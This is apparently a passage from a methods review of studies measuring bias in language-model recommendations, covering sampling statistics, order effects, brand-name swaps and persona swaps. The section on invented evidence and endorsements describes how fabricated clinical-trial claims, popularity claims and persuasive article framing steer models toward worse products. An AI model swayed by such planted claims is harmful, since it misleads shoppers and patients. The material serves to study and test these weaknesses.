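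Rienecker and colleagues made this comparison and several others like it, but some of the real-world lists do not fit the question. For running shoes, they used a list of the largest footwear companies, which also earn revenue from other kinds of shoe. For weekend trips, they compared the models' suggestions with the ten cities that receive the most international visitors, eight of which are in Asia and two in Europe. Gemini's ten most frequent suggestions were all American, and GPT-4o's were nine American cities and Barcelona. But few people cross an ocean for a weekend, and the researchers, who asked their questions in English from Sweden, did not mention where the user lived. Neither Asheville nor Bangkok is a practical weekend trip from Stockholm. A fairer test would state the user's home city and compare the answers with places a few hours away. Questions about mobile networks should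 also state where the user lives, because a Swedish household cannot use Verizon as its home provider.

### Drug brands with the same active ingredient

Medicines allow a closer comparison, because approved products with the same active ingredient can often replace one another. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study of such products, published in *Nature Health* in October 2026 by researchers at Osaka Metropolitan University and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The researchers created more than 177,000 fictional patients with different demographic and economic circumstances. Each prompt specified one of 123 combinations of disease and active ingredient, and the model had to recommend a product. They tested the closed models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, and the open-weight models Llama 4 and MedGemma.

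The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which funded the work, reports in *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026) that across about 880,000 answers, an average of 97.5% of first choices went to a single product for each combination of disease and ingredient. Each ingredient had an average of 5.5 approved products, according to Wanjek. The models tended to recommend the original brand over generic versions.

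The researchers also compared the recommendations with what doctors prescribe. Pace (2026) reports in *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi* that the models often passed over the most frequently prescribed products and recently approved ones, and sometimes named products no longer on sale. Recommending a discontinued product is clearly a mistake. The recommended products also tended to rank high in Google's results or to have a Wikipedia page. This doesn't prove that web visibility caused the preference, since an older brand may have both a web presence and a long record in medical literature.

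In a simulation, the researchers replaced the products in real prescriptions with the ones the models recommended. Annual drug costs rose by $55.6 million. Wanjek describes this increase as roughly eleven times the original total, which would put that total at about $5 million. Pace gives the same amount but calls it an increase of over 1%. The larger proportion is more plausible, because JST also says that costs could rise markedly. The simulation probably overstates what patients and insurers would pay, because American pharmacists can often substitute a generic when a prescription names a brand.

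The wording of the task may explain part of the preference for brands. The prompt had already given the active ingredient, which is usually also the name of the generic drug, so a brand name was a natural answer to a request for a product. When the researchers told the models to prioritise cheaper or generic products, the recommendations shifted somewhat but still centred on a few products. The wording therefore does not fully explain the concentration.

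### Why questions are the sampled unit

Chance can still affect the results of the drug study, because its 880,000 answers cover only 123 combinations of disease and ingredient. If a model recommends the same product to nearly every patient with a given combination, adding another thousand patients reveals almost nothing about how it handles other drugs.

The same thing happens with paraphrases. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how often a model recommends Alder, and writes 20 questions with five paraphrases of each. If a question about fast boiling leads to Alder in one wording, it will probably do so in the other four, so the 100 answers are not 100 independent pieces of evidence. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the variation in the answers that lies between questions and not within them. With n answers in total and m for each question,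 the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.8, then n_eff = 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), so the 100 answers contain about as much information as 24 independent ones. If Alder appears in 60% of them, treating every answer as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. Using the effective sample size widens it to about 40% to 80%.

More paraphrases would barely narrow this interval. With 50 paraphrases of each question, the researcher would have 1,000 answers, but they would be worth only 25 independent ones. One answer to each of 100 different questions would be worth 100, provided the questions are not close copies of one another. In the drug study, if ρ were 0.95 within each combination, one model's 177,000 answers would be worth about 130 independent ones.

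Researchers can also calculate the interval without estimating ρ, by resampling whole questions. Suppose Alder appears in all five answers to 12 of 20 questions and in none of the answers to the other eight. The researcher draws 20 questions at random from this set, allowing repeats, and keeps the five answers to each question together. One draw might include 15 questions that lead to Alder, for an inclusion rate of 75%. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the rates run from about 40% to 80%. Drawing individual answers would give a narrower range, about 50% to 70%, because it would treat each paraphrase as new evidence.

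When comparing two models, the researcher should use the same questions for both in each draw and calculate the difference between their results. Otherwise, variation in the questions can hide a real difference. With only a few questions, even this method tends to produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

The unit to resample also depends on the claim. Rienecker and colleagues used the nine categories of user as the observations in their significance tests, so they did not treat every answer as independent. Their results can support a claim about other kinds of user asking about laptops. A claim about shopping advice in general would need resampling by topic, and the study had only ten.

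### Common failures and how to spot them

Badly worded questions can bias a result even when its interval is narrow. If every question asks which kettle is "best right now", the words "right now" may lead the model to favour new releases or brands that have recently been in the news. In a product with web search, they may also trigger a search. If a result shrinks or reverses when the researcher removes one phrasing, as when Parikh's models switched from Nike to Brooks, the wording may be responsible. Reporting the inclusion rate separately for each phrasing shows such changes.

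Refusals can distort the count too. In ChoiceEval, GPT-4o gave a direct recommendation 97.5% of the time and Gemini 73%. Suppose a model names Alder in 60 of 100 answers and recommends nothing in 25. Alder's inclusion rate is 60% of all answers, but 80% of the answers that recommend something. Both figures are useful, but a comparison between models should use the same denominator for each. *User Beware*, a series of cases on drug doses for patients with kidney impairment, found that when users repeated the same prompts, the recommended daily dose varied by an average of 108% for Claude and 469% for ChatGPT. Claude sometimes declined to recommend a dose, and its figure leaves out those replies. A total smaller than the number of prompts sent suggests that refusals were left out.

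Signs of extraction trouble include repeated names, lists of the wrong length and many names that match nothing. When Di Palma and colleagues first gave ChatGPT a user's history and asked for 50 recommendations, about 71% of the lists were too short or contained repeats. Adding examples to the prompt still left duplicates in about 44% of the lists, and with step-by-step reasoning the model ran out of space after about 26 items. They tried 30 prompts and chose one that told ChatGPT to act as a recommender system, which eliminated the duplicates. The results therefore describe answers to a prompt that few ordinary users would write.

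They also excluded recommendations they could not match to the dataset, so they could compare ChatGPT fairly with conventional recommender systems. But they had already removed every item with fewer than ten recorded interactions. An obscure film was therefore more likely to be left out of the count than a famous one, which could make ChatGPT's recommendations look more mainstream than they were. A researcher can check for this by reading a sample of the unmatched titles.

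A model may also have seen public rating datasets in training. MovieLens, the film dataset in this study, has been available to researchers for decades. A model that has memorised parts of it could reproduce a user's recorded choices without being able to predict what a new user would like. One sign of memorisation is that the model can complete a record word for word from its first few entries. Another is a sharp drop in accuracy on data collected after the model's training ended, which is why Liu and colleagues tested citations only on papers newer than the models' training data. Researchers can search a fully open model's training data for the records.

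## Changing one thing about the options: brand, wording, source and order

Open questions can measure how often a model names Alder, but not how much of that is due to the name rather than the kettle's merits. A swap test changes the name on one kettle and keeps the rest of the list the same. If the recommendation then changes, the name is probably the cause.

There are two other possible causes. The model may favour whichever kettle comes first in the list, and it may react to almost any change of wording. A sound test therefore balances the order of the options and includes a placebo, a trivial change that should make no difference.

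Researchers can also study many details at once by randomising them all. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), researchers built a mock shopping page with eight products and generated 500 versions of it for each product category. They shuffled the products, randomly assigned tags such as "Sponsored", and randomly varied prices, ratings and review counts. Because the tags were assigned at random, differences in product quality can't explain a tag's average effect on the AI shopper.

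### The order of the options

A position effect occurs when the order of the options alone changes the recommendation. The AI shopper in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) chose the first-listed product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the other information gave it little reason to prefer either product.

The effect of order varies greatly between models. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended a hotel 2.1 percentage points less often when it was listed second than when it was listed first, and 3.7 points less often when it was listed fifth. Order barely affected most of the models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. Other models favour the last option. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports 27 runs in which a model chose between two texts. The share of choices that went to the first text ranged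 from 11% for GPT-3.5 to 92% for the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B.

Showing every pair in both orders cancels the effect of order in the average, but hides how many choices depended on it. A model that always picks the first option picks each of two brands 50% of the time, just like a model with no preference. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) had models compare pairs of cars in both orders, and the open-weight Llama-8B picked the first-listed car both times in 94 of 367 comparisons. *A Cue's Hidden Price* leaves Llama-3.1-8B out of one comparison between models because position drove its choices. This is a practical problem because small downloadable models are popular in academic research.

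Suppose order decides a share p of the pairs, and a brand wins a share c of the rest. If every pair appears in both orders, the brand's overall share is

s = p/2 + (1 − p)c

In one of the 27 runs, Llama 3.1 70B chose between product descriptions written by people and by language models. It chose the model's text 63% of the time when it had written that text itself, and 83% when another model had. This difference came almost entirely from order, which decided 72% of the pairs in the first case and 26% in the second. Solving for c gives about 96% and 95%, so the difference is not good evidence of a bias against its own writing.

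For longer lists, researchers can rotate the options so each appears equally often in every position. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) instead shuffles the same list several times and compares the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau. A low average tau means order strongly influences the rankings.

A model may also prefer the label "A" to the label "B", regardless of which comes first. The hotel researchers planned to use the probability of each letter to separate this preference from the effect of order, but none of the models they reached through providers returned usable probabilities. They could have read these directly from an open-weight model.

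### Placebo changes

*Compared to What?* shows why a bias test needs a placebo, for which it uses paraphrasing. On 919 medical exam questions, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when the researchers changed the patient's gender and in 14.1% when they reworded a sentence, so the first figure alone does not show gender bias.

The placebo rewording should alter about as much text as the swap, because larger edits tend to change more answers. A simpler placebo is to add the same irrelevant sentence to every prompt. For a brand test, replacing one invented name with another of similar length would be a good placebo.

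Counting changed answers can miss a bias, because the count ignores direction. Suppose a paraphrase moves seven answers in 100 towards Alder and seven away, while a swap moves 14 towards Alder. Both change 14% of the answers, but Alder gains 14 points from the swap and nothing from the paraphrase. *Compared to What?* tested for direction in a task where models guessed people's occupations from biographies, and found a clear gender bias. The count also misses a fall from 95% to 85% in the probability of an answer, because the model still gives the same answer. Detecting such a shift requires the probabilities or many repeated samples.

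### Identical products with different names

Brand familiarity bias is a model's tendency to favour a familiar brand over an unfamiliar one when the product information is the same. *Incumbent Advantage* measures it for skincare. Chu and Hou chose a leading brand for each of four product types, such as CeraVe for moisturisers, and invented nine rivals for each, such as PureGlow Essence. They dropped any invented name that had more than 100 Google results or that the models associated with a specific product. The ten products of each type had the same active ingredients, volume and price, and each had a 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. Three closed models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, then recommended one of the ten to a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin, in English or Chinese.

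The real brand won all 670 valid trials. If names made no difference, each product would win about 10% of the time. Chu and Hou divide the observed 100% by this 10% to get an index of 10, the highest possible value.

Next, the real brand faced one invented rival at a time. With identical specifications the rival won 4% to 6% of the time, and with clearly better ones it won about 97%. To find the turning point, Chu and Hou gave the rival leads of different sizes. At the smallest lead in rating, 0.1 stars, its share of wins jumped from 6.0% to 64.3%. A straight line between those two results reaches 50% at

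0.1 × (50 − 6.0) / (64.3 − 6.0) ≈ 0.075 stars

By the same method, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews would also let the rival win half the time.

In a final test, the models ranked ten products whose specifications ranged from poor to excellent. The specifications explained 82.4% of the variance in rank, list position 6.5% and brand only 1.2%.

A brand can win every trial and yet explain only 1.2% of the variance if a familiar name works like a small bonus. Suppose a model scores kettles on their rating, price and reviews, and adds a little for a familiar name. Among otherwise identical kettles, the familiar name wins every time, as long as the bonus is larger than the chance variation in scores. A rival with a slightly higher rating can still outweigh the bonus and win. Across kettles that range from poor to excellent, the bonus rarely changes the order, so it explains little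 of the variance.

The average ranks fit this account. Real and invented brands both ranked first with excellent specifications and close to tenth with poor ones. With medium specifications, the real brand had an average rank of 1.50 and the invented one 5.62.

The 0.075 stars is an average over models that behave very differently. At the smallest lead in rating, the rival won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 83% with Gemini and 22% with Claude. With Claude, the rival's share levelled off at 42.5%, so it did not win half the time at any lead tested. The 1.2% depends on the mix of products and on how often the real brand appeared. A test with only medium specifications would have given the brand a much larger share. The published averages and shares are consistent with each other if about one observation in ten concerned the real brand. With equal numbers of real and invented brands, the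 1.2% would have been roughly 3%.

The products' short neutral descriptions also differed, though this is unlikely to explain 670 wins in a row. A more serious limitation is that every rival was invented, so the models may have distrusted unknown names more than they favoured CeraVe. Chu and Hou reject this explanation because such a small lead was enough to overcome the disadvantage. They also repeated the test with cables and batteries and found Anker harder to beat than Duracell, which a general distrust of unknown names would not explain. But a small lead could also overcome mild distrust, and the models could have both this distrust and a stronger preference for Anker than for Duracell.

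### The same swap on full product pages

Testing a little-known real brand can help separate the two explanations, and Monaco and colleagues did this in their Study 2 (a later section covers Study 1). They took 24 Italian shopping questions and collected five product pages for each from brands' official websites. For each question, they chose the page that models had ranked closest to the middle as the target and replaced every name in it with a placeholder. They could then attribute the same text to its true brand, a better-known brand, a lesser-known one or an invented one, while keeping the other four pages unchanged.

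The design had five sets of names, four versions of the text, and ten balanced page orders that each ran twice. Four models ranked the pages without web search: the closed GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2. The total is

24 questions × 5 sets of names × 4 texts × 20 runs × 4 models = 38,400 rankings

The target's average rank worsened from 3.21 to 3.65 when invented names replaced the true ones, which is the 0.44-place advantage mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.69). About 0.30 places came from the brand name and 0.14 from the product name. A lesser-known real brand with an invented product still ranked 0.19 places above the invented brand, even though the text described another company's product. Some of the advantage is therefore one that any name familiar to the model has over an unfamiliar name.

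DeepSeek favoured the true brand by 0.24 places, while the three closed models favoured it by 0.42 to 0.57. DeepSeek is the only open-weight model of the four, so this does not show that open-weight models are less biased in general. DeepSeek's bias may be smaller because it recognises these brands less well. It identified the brand behind a page without names in 14% of attempts, compared with 65% for Gemini.

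Order affected the ranking here too. The target's average rank was 3.27 when it was listed first and 3.54 when it was listed last, a difference more than half the size of the brand effect.

Monaco and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rewrite the target page in three ways without adding or removing facts. One version put the decisive information first under headings, another read more smoothly, and the third sounded more authoritative. On average the rewrites raised the page by only 0.02 places, and the confidence interval excludes a gain above 0.05. The rewrites also serve as a placebo for the brand test. Because they barely moved the page on average, a general sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain the effect of 0.44 in that test.

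### Why one effect is so much larger

Chu and Hou's ten products were tied, so a small bonus was enough to decide the winner. Monaco and colleagues' pages described different products, so a name could change the order only when the model already rated two pages similarly. Chu and Hou's rankings also show that a name's effect depends on the products being compared, since the real name raised a product by 4.1 places at medium quality but made no difference at high quality.

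The two studies also use different measures. One counts first choices, so a slight but consistent preference scores 100%. The other averages ranks, which shows how far the product moved. A page with an average rank of 3.65 can rise by at most 2.65 places, so the rise of 0.44 is a sixth of the possible gain.

The choice of brands probably widened the gap. Chu and Hou set a category leader against nine unknown names. Each leader had appeared in every list when they asked the models in English for their top five brands. Monaco and colleagues instead started with a mid-ranked page and kept four real competitors beside it. They also found the largest effect in fashion and beauty, at 0.68 places, and the smallest in sport, at 0.26, so brand names may have a large effect in skincare.

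The figure of 0.44 places is the better guide for someone comparing real product pages, because shops rarely offer ten products with identical ratings and prices. But near-ties are common for goods like batteries and cables, and in those cases the model may recommend the familiar brand most of the time.

### Why invented evidence worked and honest rewriting did not

Chu and Hou also tested whether advertising copy could help an invented brand beat a real one with the same specifications. The most effective copy claimed that dermatologists had helped to develop the product and cited a nonexistent peer-reviewed trial of 120 people as confirmation that it worked. With this copy, the invented brand won 73.3% of contests, compared with about 4% without it. The effect was equal to a lead of 0.17 stars. The brand won 50.7% with claims about popularity and user satisfaction, 11.6% with copy about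 limited supply, and 9.6% with warnings about the harm of going without the product.

The clinical claim gave the model new information, which would have been a good reason to choose the product if true. Monaco and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Chu and Hou's because their own rewrites added no information. To keep the information the same, they checked that every number was unchanged, kept the length within 15% of the original, and used a second model to look for added or missing facts.

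Other results from Chu and Hou support that explanation. The phrase "Formulated with dermatologist input" won only 12% to 15% of contests, depending on the model, so an authoritative tone without specific evidence did little. Copy about limited supply contained specific facts, but none about quality. Exaggeration could also backfire. A version that added a university laboratory, a journal and an award won every contest with Gemini but only 8.8% with Claude.

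The tie is a second reason for the difference. In Chu and Hou's test, the fake trial was the only thing that set one product apart, whereas Monaco and colleagues' pages already differed in many ways. When one of nine invented brands used the clinical claim, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine used it, the claim no longer set any of them apart, and the real brand's share recovered to 93.8%. Neither study separates the effect of new information from the effect of a tie. A researcher could separate them by adding the fake trial to one of Monaco and colleagues' full pages, and by trying an honest rewrite on one of ten identical products.

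### Endorsements and popularity claims for a slightly worse option

A model more clearly makes a mistake when a claim leads it to choose an option that fits the request less well. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, built 200 cases each for shopping, hiring and choosing research papers. In shopping, one product met all of the user's requirements and the others each missed one. In hiring, the best candidate met three criteria and the others met two. They first measured how often a model picked the best option, then added a claim to one of the worse options and measured again.

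In shopping, they added a claim that the worse product had sold thousands of units. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86% to 66.5%, and that of DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers count as closed although its weights are public, fell from 89.5% to 71%. Gemini 3 Pro dropped the most, from 84% to 55.5%. (Tang and colleagues give this fall as 24.5 points, but the two figures differ by 28.5.)

In hiring, they tested an endorsement from a figure such as a chief executive. They also added irrelevant sentences to a candidate's details as a separate test, which can serve as a placebo. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

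| Model | Endorsement | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.5 | 29 |

Only Gemini 3 Pro lost much more accuracy from the endorsement than from the irrelevant sentence. For the other three models, the test gives little evidence that authority in particular caused the loss. The comparison is rough, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy before anything was added ranged from 56.5% to 91% across the hiring tests. An irrelevant sentence can also make a candidate stand out, so it may not be a neutral placebo.

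An endorsement, like a familiar brand, has the most influence when the options are close in quality. When the worse candidates met one criterion fewer than the best, an endorsement reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% to 73.5%. When they met two fewer, its accuracy stayed at about 99%.

### Comparison articles and named sources

To answer many shoppers' questions, a model draws on third-party articles that compare several products. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud) describes FramingBench, which tests how the writing of such articles affects recommendations. It applies 19 persuasion techniques from advertising and communication research to articles in ten product categories, without changing the product specifications. All seven models, including Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4, changed their rankings. The strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases.

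This seems to conflict with the 0.02 places that Monaco and colleagues found for honest rewriting, but they rewrote a seller's own page and prohibited new judgements, promises and quotations. An article that compares products can steer the reader through emphasis and opinion, and a model may treat it as independent advice. The 76% is also for the most effective of 19 techniques, so a typical one achieves less. For comparison, if an article covered five equally good products, each would come first 20% of the time by chance.

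The publisher's name can also affect which article a model prefers. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, ten of them open-weight. The models saw pairs of articles with the same meaning but different named sources and were asked which was better, with order controlled for. Papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of their comparisons when the topic was medicine and 19% when it was computer vision. This is a sensible use of reputation, since a leading medical journal is not an authority on computer vision.

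Their test on real news is more concerning. For each of 3,855 events, models chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models preferred the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the choices largely followed the names. Telling the models not to favour any source barely reduced the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

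The smaller models had weaker preferences, so a researcher who tests only a small open-weight model could underestimate the bias of a large closed one. Size isn't the only influence, since two models built from the same version of Llama but with different post-training had markedly different preferences. The form of a source's name also matters. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in 53% under its X handle.

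### Existing plans and new ones

A swap can also change whether an option is already in place. Status quo bias is a preference for keeping things as they are. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study of this bias in climate-related advice, on topics such as cars, recipes, home heating and public policy. The researchers wrote more than 7,500 queries and gave each one to at least six of 11 models, nearly 55,000 prompts in total. When asked whether to go ahead with a plan, the models answered yes for 70% of plans already in place and 34% of new ones.

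If the plans are otherwise the same, a judge who considered only their merits would approve both kinds equally often. Some of the 36-point gap could still be reasonable caution, because stopping an existing plan can waste money already committed and disrupt people who rely on it, while a new plan carries risks that nobody has yet observed. A stricter test would state the expense and disruption of switching and make them equal in both versions.

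The study compares the models' advice on cars with a different standard, actual sales. Models recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where they sell very well, than to users in Canada. In both countries, though, electric cars made up a smaller share of recommendations than of sales, possibly because the models' training data describes earlier years, when electric cars were less common. A researcher could check this by adding current sales figures to the prompt and asking again.

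## Changing one thing about the user: gender, race, income, place and language

A swap test can also keep the request fixed and change the person who makes it. A researcher might ask "Which five laptops should I consider?" many times, each time after a different persona (a short description of the user). If the lists for a man and a woman differ more than two lists for the same person do, and more than a trivial rewording would cause, the description probably made the difference.

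A persona can state a characteristic, as in "I am a Black woman", or hint at it through a name, a dialect or a grammatical ending. An explicit label makes clear what changed, but few people tell a chatbot their race before asking about laptops, and a model may reasonably treat a detail as relevant because the user mentioned it. Hints are closer to everyday use but harder to interpret. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, note that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship, so replacing one name with another can change several things.

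### Measuring the overlap between two lists

The usual measure of how similar two lists are is the Jaccard overlap, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in both lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a model recommends Apple, Dell, Lenovo, HP and Asus to one user, and Apple, Dell, Lenovo, Acer and Microsoft to another. The two lists name seven brands in total, and three appear in both, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

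Whether 0.43 is low depends on how much the lists vary when the user stays the same. If two lists for the same user also overlap by 0.43 on average, there is no sign that the persona changed which brands appear. If repeated lists usually share four of their five brands, their overlap is 4/6, or 0.67, and changing the user has lowered it by 0.24. In the study by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers to repeated shopping questions overlapped by only 18%. When answers vary that much, an overlap of 0.2 between a man's list and a woman's would be no evidence of bias.

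Keita and colleagues used this measure on job recommendations. They made male and female versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, with the same work history, education and skills, and asked five models which jobs would suit the candidate. For GPT-4o-mini, the top five jobs for the two versions had an average overlap of 0.37, so they usually shared two or three titles. The researchers compared such figures with the overlap between two answers to the same prompt, but they repeated prompts for only eight résumés, too few for a precise comparison.

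The overlap also doesn't show whether a woman gets worse jobs or only different jobs of the same kind, and it counts "software engineer" and "software developer" as different. When Keita and colleagues sorted the titles by type of work, they found only a slight tendency to give the male versions more managerial jobs. To find out who benefits from a difference, a researcher needs a scale such as price, salary or the share of science courses.

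### When a different answer is justified

Under the standard of equal advice for equal relevant needs, giving users different advice is sometimes good service. For example, a person might add any of three details to the question about laptops.

"My budget is $500" is a requirement. A model that ignored it would be giving bad advice, so the lists should change.

The case of a user who says "I earn $30,000 a year" is less clear. Income limits what people can afford, but it doesn't determine what they want to spend on a laptop. Someone on a low income may need a powerful machine for work, and a rich person may only want to read email. Cheaper suggestions might help the low-income user or might leave out the right product. A model could avoid guessing by asking for a budget or by showing the same range of prices to users of any income.

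"My name is Emily" contains no information about what the laptop is for. If a model uses the name to guess, users who differ from their group get worse advice, and they can't correct a guess they don't know about. This is a problem even if women and men buy different laptops on average, in which case a model that knows nothing else may guess right more often by using the name. A wrong guess does much more harm when the recommendation is for a degree course than when it is for a film.

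One way to separate personalisation from unfair treatment is to have the user state a preference and see whether the difference in recommendations disappears. It should disappear if the model was using the changed attribute only to guess that preference.

### Flights for rich and poor users

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University ran this test in *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), as part of about 325,000 runs with 13 models. Each model worked as an agent that could search a database and look up information about the user before answering. It recommended five options from a fixed set of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programmes in computer science.

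The 32 fictional users were all called Alex. They combined five characteristics with two levels each: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Sixteen users were wealthy and sixteen were short of money, with the other four characteristics balanced between the groups. The gap is the average price of the options recommended to the wealthy users minus the average for the poorer ones. These are some of the gaps when the agent could look up the whole profile:

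| Model | Weights | Flights | Insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | $177 | $217 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | $141 | $133 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Open | $138 | $195 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | $92 | $122 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Open | $14 | $17 |
| GPT-5-nano | Closed | $13 | $56 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every domain where they gave enough valid answers. The two larger Qwen models had price gaps within the range of those of the closed models. The smallest Qwen model had almost no price gap, but it looked up the user's finances in only 30% of runs. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% of runs and still recommended flights at similar prices to both groups. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model never found the financial information or that it made little use of what it found.

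These figures are averages across four kinds of request: simply a flight, the cheapest flight, the most comfortable flight, and a flight under $200. For requests that simply asked for a flight, Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the difference could be helpful, since wealthy people may prefer a better seat. Compared with runs in which the agent knew nothing about the user, the profile lowered the average price by $51 for poorer users but also raised it by $85 for wealthy ones.

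That defence is much weaker when users ask for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to this request with flights averaging $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer users. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, at $21, and Claude Opus 4.8, at $20. A $200 limit nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini. However, each price is an average over five suggestions, so a list that began with the cheapest flight and added four more expensive alternatives would count as expensive. The price of the first suggestion would be a better test of whether the agent followed the request.

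The agents could also infer wealth from an inbox of ten emails. When they saw only the subject lines, no model had a significant gap. When Claude Opus 4.8 could open just two emails, its gap on flights was $248, larger than with the full profile. The gap fell to $59 with the whole inbox. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the other emails dilute the effect of the financial ones. Gemini, for example, opened both financial emails first in 97% of the runs with a limit of two.

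Blocking access to the financial part of the profile reduced the gap on flights to between −$11 and $17 for every model. Privacy controls are probably less effective than this suggests, because the researchers had balanced the other characteristics between rich and poor users, so a job or neighbourhood gave no information about a user's wealth. In real life it usually does, and an agent could use it instead of the financial data. Blocking only employment even increased GPT-5.5's gap on insurance, from $122 to $171 a month.

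The users and emails were fictional, and the agents ran in the researchers' own software. According to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026), OpenAI responded that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product.

### Products for a stated gender and race

Some studies count differences as bias even though their prompts requested them. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products for each of 15 groups, such as Asian women or Black men, and collected 15 answers per group. They looked for words that were unusually common in the recommendations for one group. These included "hair", "beard" and "lotion" for Black people, "facial", "tea" and "rice" for Asian people, "headphones" and "smartwatch" for white people, and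 "shaver" and "speaker" for men. No word stood out for women or for Latino people.

Xu and colleagues also removed words for race and gender from the answers and trained a simple classifier to tell the groups apart. It distinguished the other racial groups from white people with 98% accuracy and classified gender with 70% accuracy. Guessing between two equal-sized groups would be about 50% accurate. This method deals well with chance variation, because random differences between the training answers don't help to classify new ones.

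The experiment's weakness is its prompt, which told GPT-4o to explain why people in the group would need or benefit from each product. It would have been hard to follow that instruction while giving every group the same list. The experiment therefore shows which stereotypes GPT-4o draws on when asked to tailor products to a race or gender, but not whether it would also tailor them for a user who mentioned their race or gender in passing.

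### Study advice and grammatical gender

In Italian, users often reveal their gender without meaning to. A man who is undecided about his studies calls himself "uno studente" and "indeciso", and a woman "una studentessa" and "indecisa". In *Beyond Names*, Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues (2026) used these forms in prompts asking 11 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to recommend five degree courses. The prompts didn't mention the student's interests or marks.

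In one pair of answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended five courses to each student. Both lists included computer engineering as well as economics and management. The man's other three courses were medicine, communication and biotechnology, and the woman's were nursing, linguistic mediation and psychology. Two of the eight different courses appear on both lists, an overlap of 0.25. The temperature was zero, so chance should have had little influence on either list.

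To measure direction, Benedetto and colleagues scored each list for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). A STEM course earned 5 points in first place, 4 in second and so on down to 1, so a list could score at most 15. They compared groups using the earth mover's distance, which here is the average number of points by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. The distance was 1.20 points between masculine and feminine prompts, with STEM courses less prominent for women, and 0.33 points between masculine and gender-neutral prompts.

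Adding typical male and female first names raised the distance between men and women from 1.20 to 1.73, so grammatical gender alone produced 69% of the difference seen with names. The paper's figure of up to 76% comes from a second measure, which condenses the ranking of 14 subject areas into two numbers. The share was 76% for one number and 61% for the other.

Much of the effect came from prompts written in the second person. The prompts began "I am a student", "You are a student", or "My son" or "My daughter". In prompts without names, the distance between masculine and feminine versions was 2.62 points in the second person but only 0.50 in the first and 0.57 in the third. A real student would write in the first person, while "You are a student" tells the model to play the part. The large figure is therefore more relevant to people who use models to simulate students than to students seeking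 advice.

Small distances should also be compared with those expected by chance, because this measure is never negative and random variation alone pushes it above zero. Among third-person prompts, the masculine ones were further from a prompt with no information about the student (0.61) than from the feminine ones (0.57). The first-person result is somewhat clearer, because masculine and neutral prompts were only 0.20 apart. Benedetto and colleagues tested no open-weight models and warn that the results may not apply to them.

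### Dialect and mixed language

In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) used six open-weight models, two each from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and gpt-oss families. For each request, they gave the model a new random list of 100 American and 100 Indian restaurants and asked for the best 20. The requests were in Southern American English, Indian English or a mixture of Hindi and English. The lists contained only the restaurants' names, so a choice that ignored cuisine would include about ten American and ten Indian restaurants.

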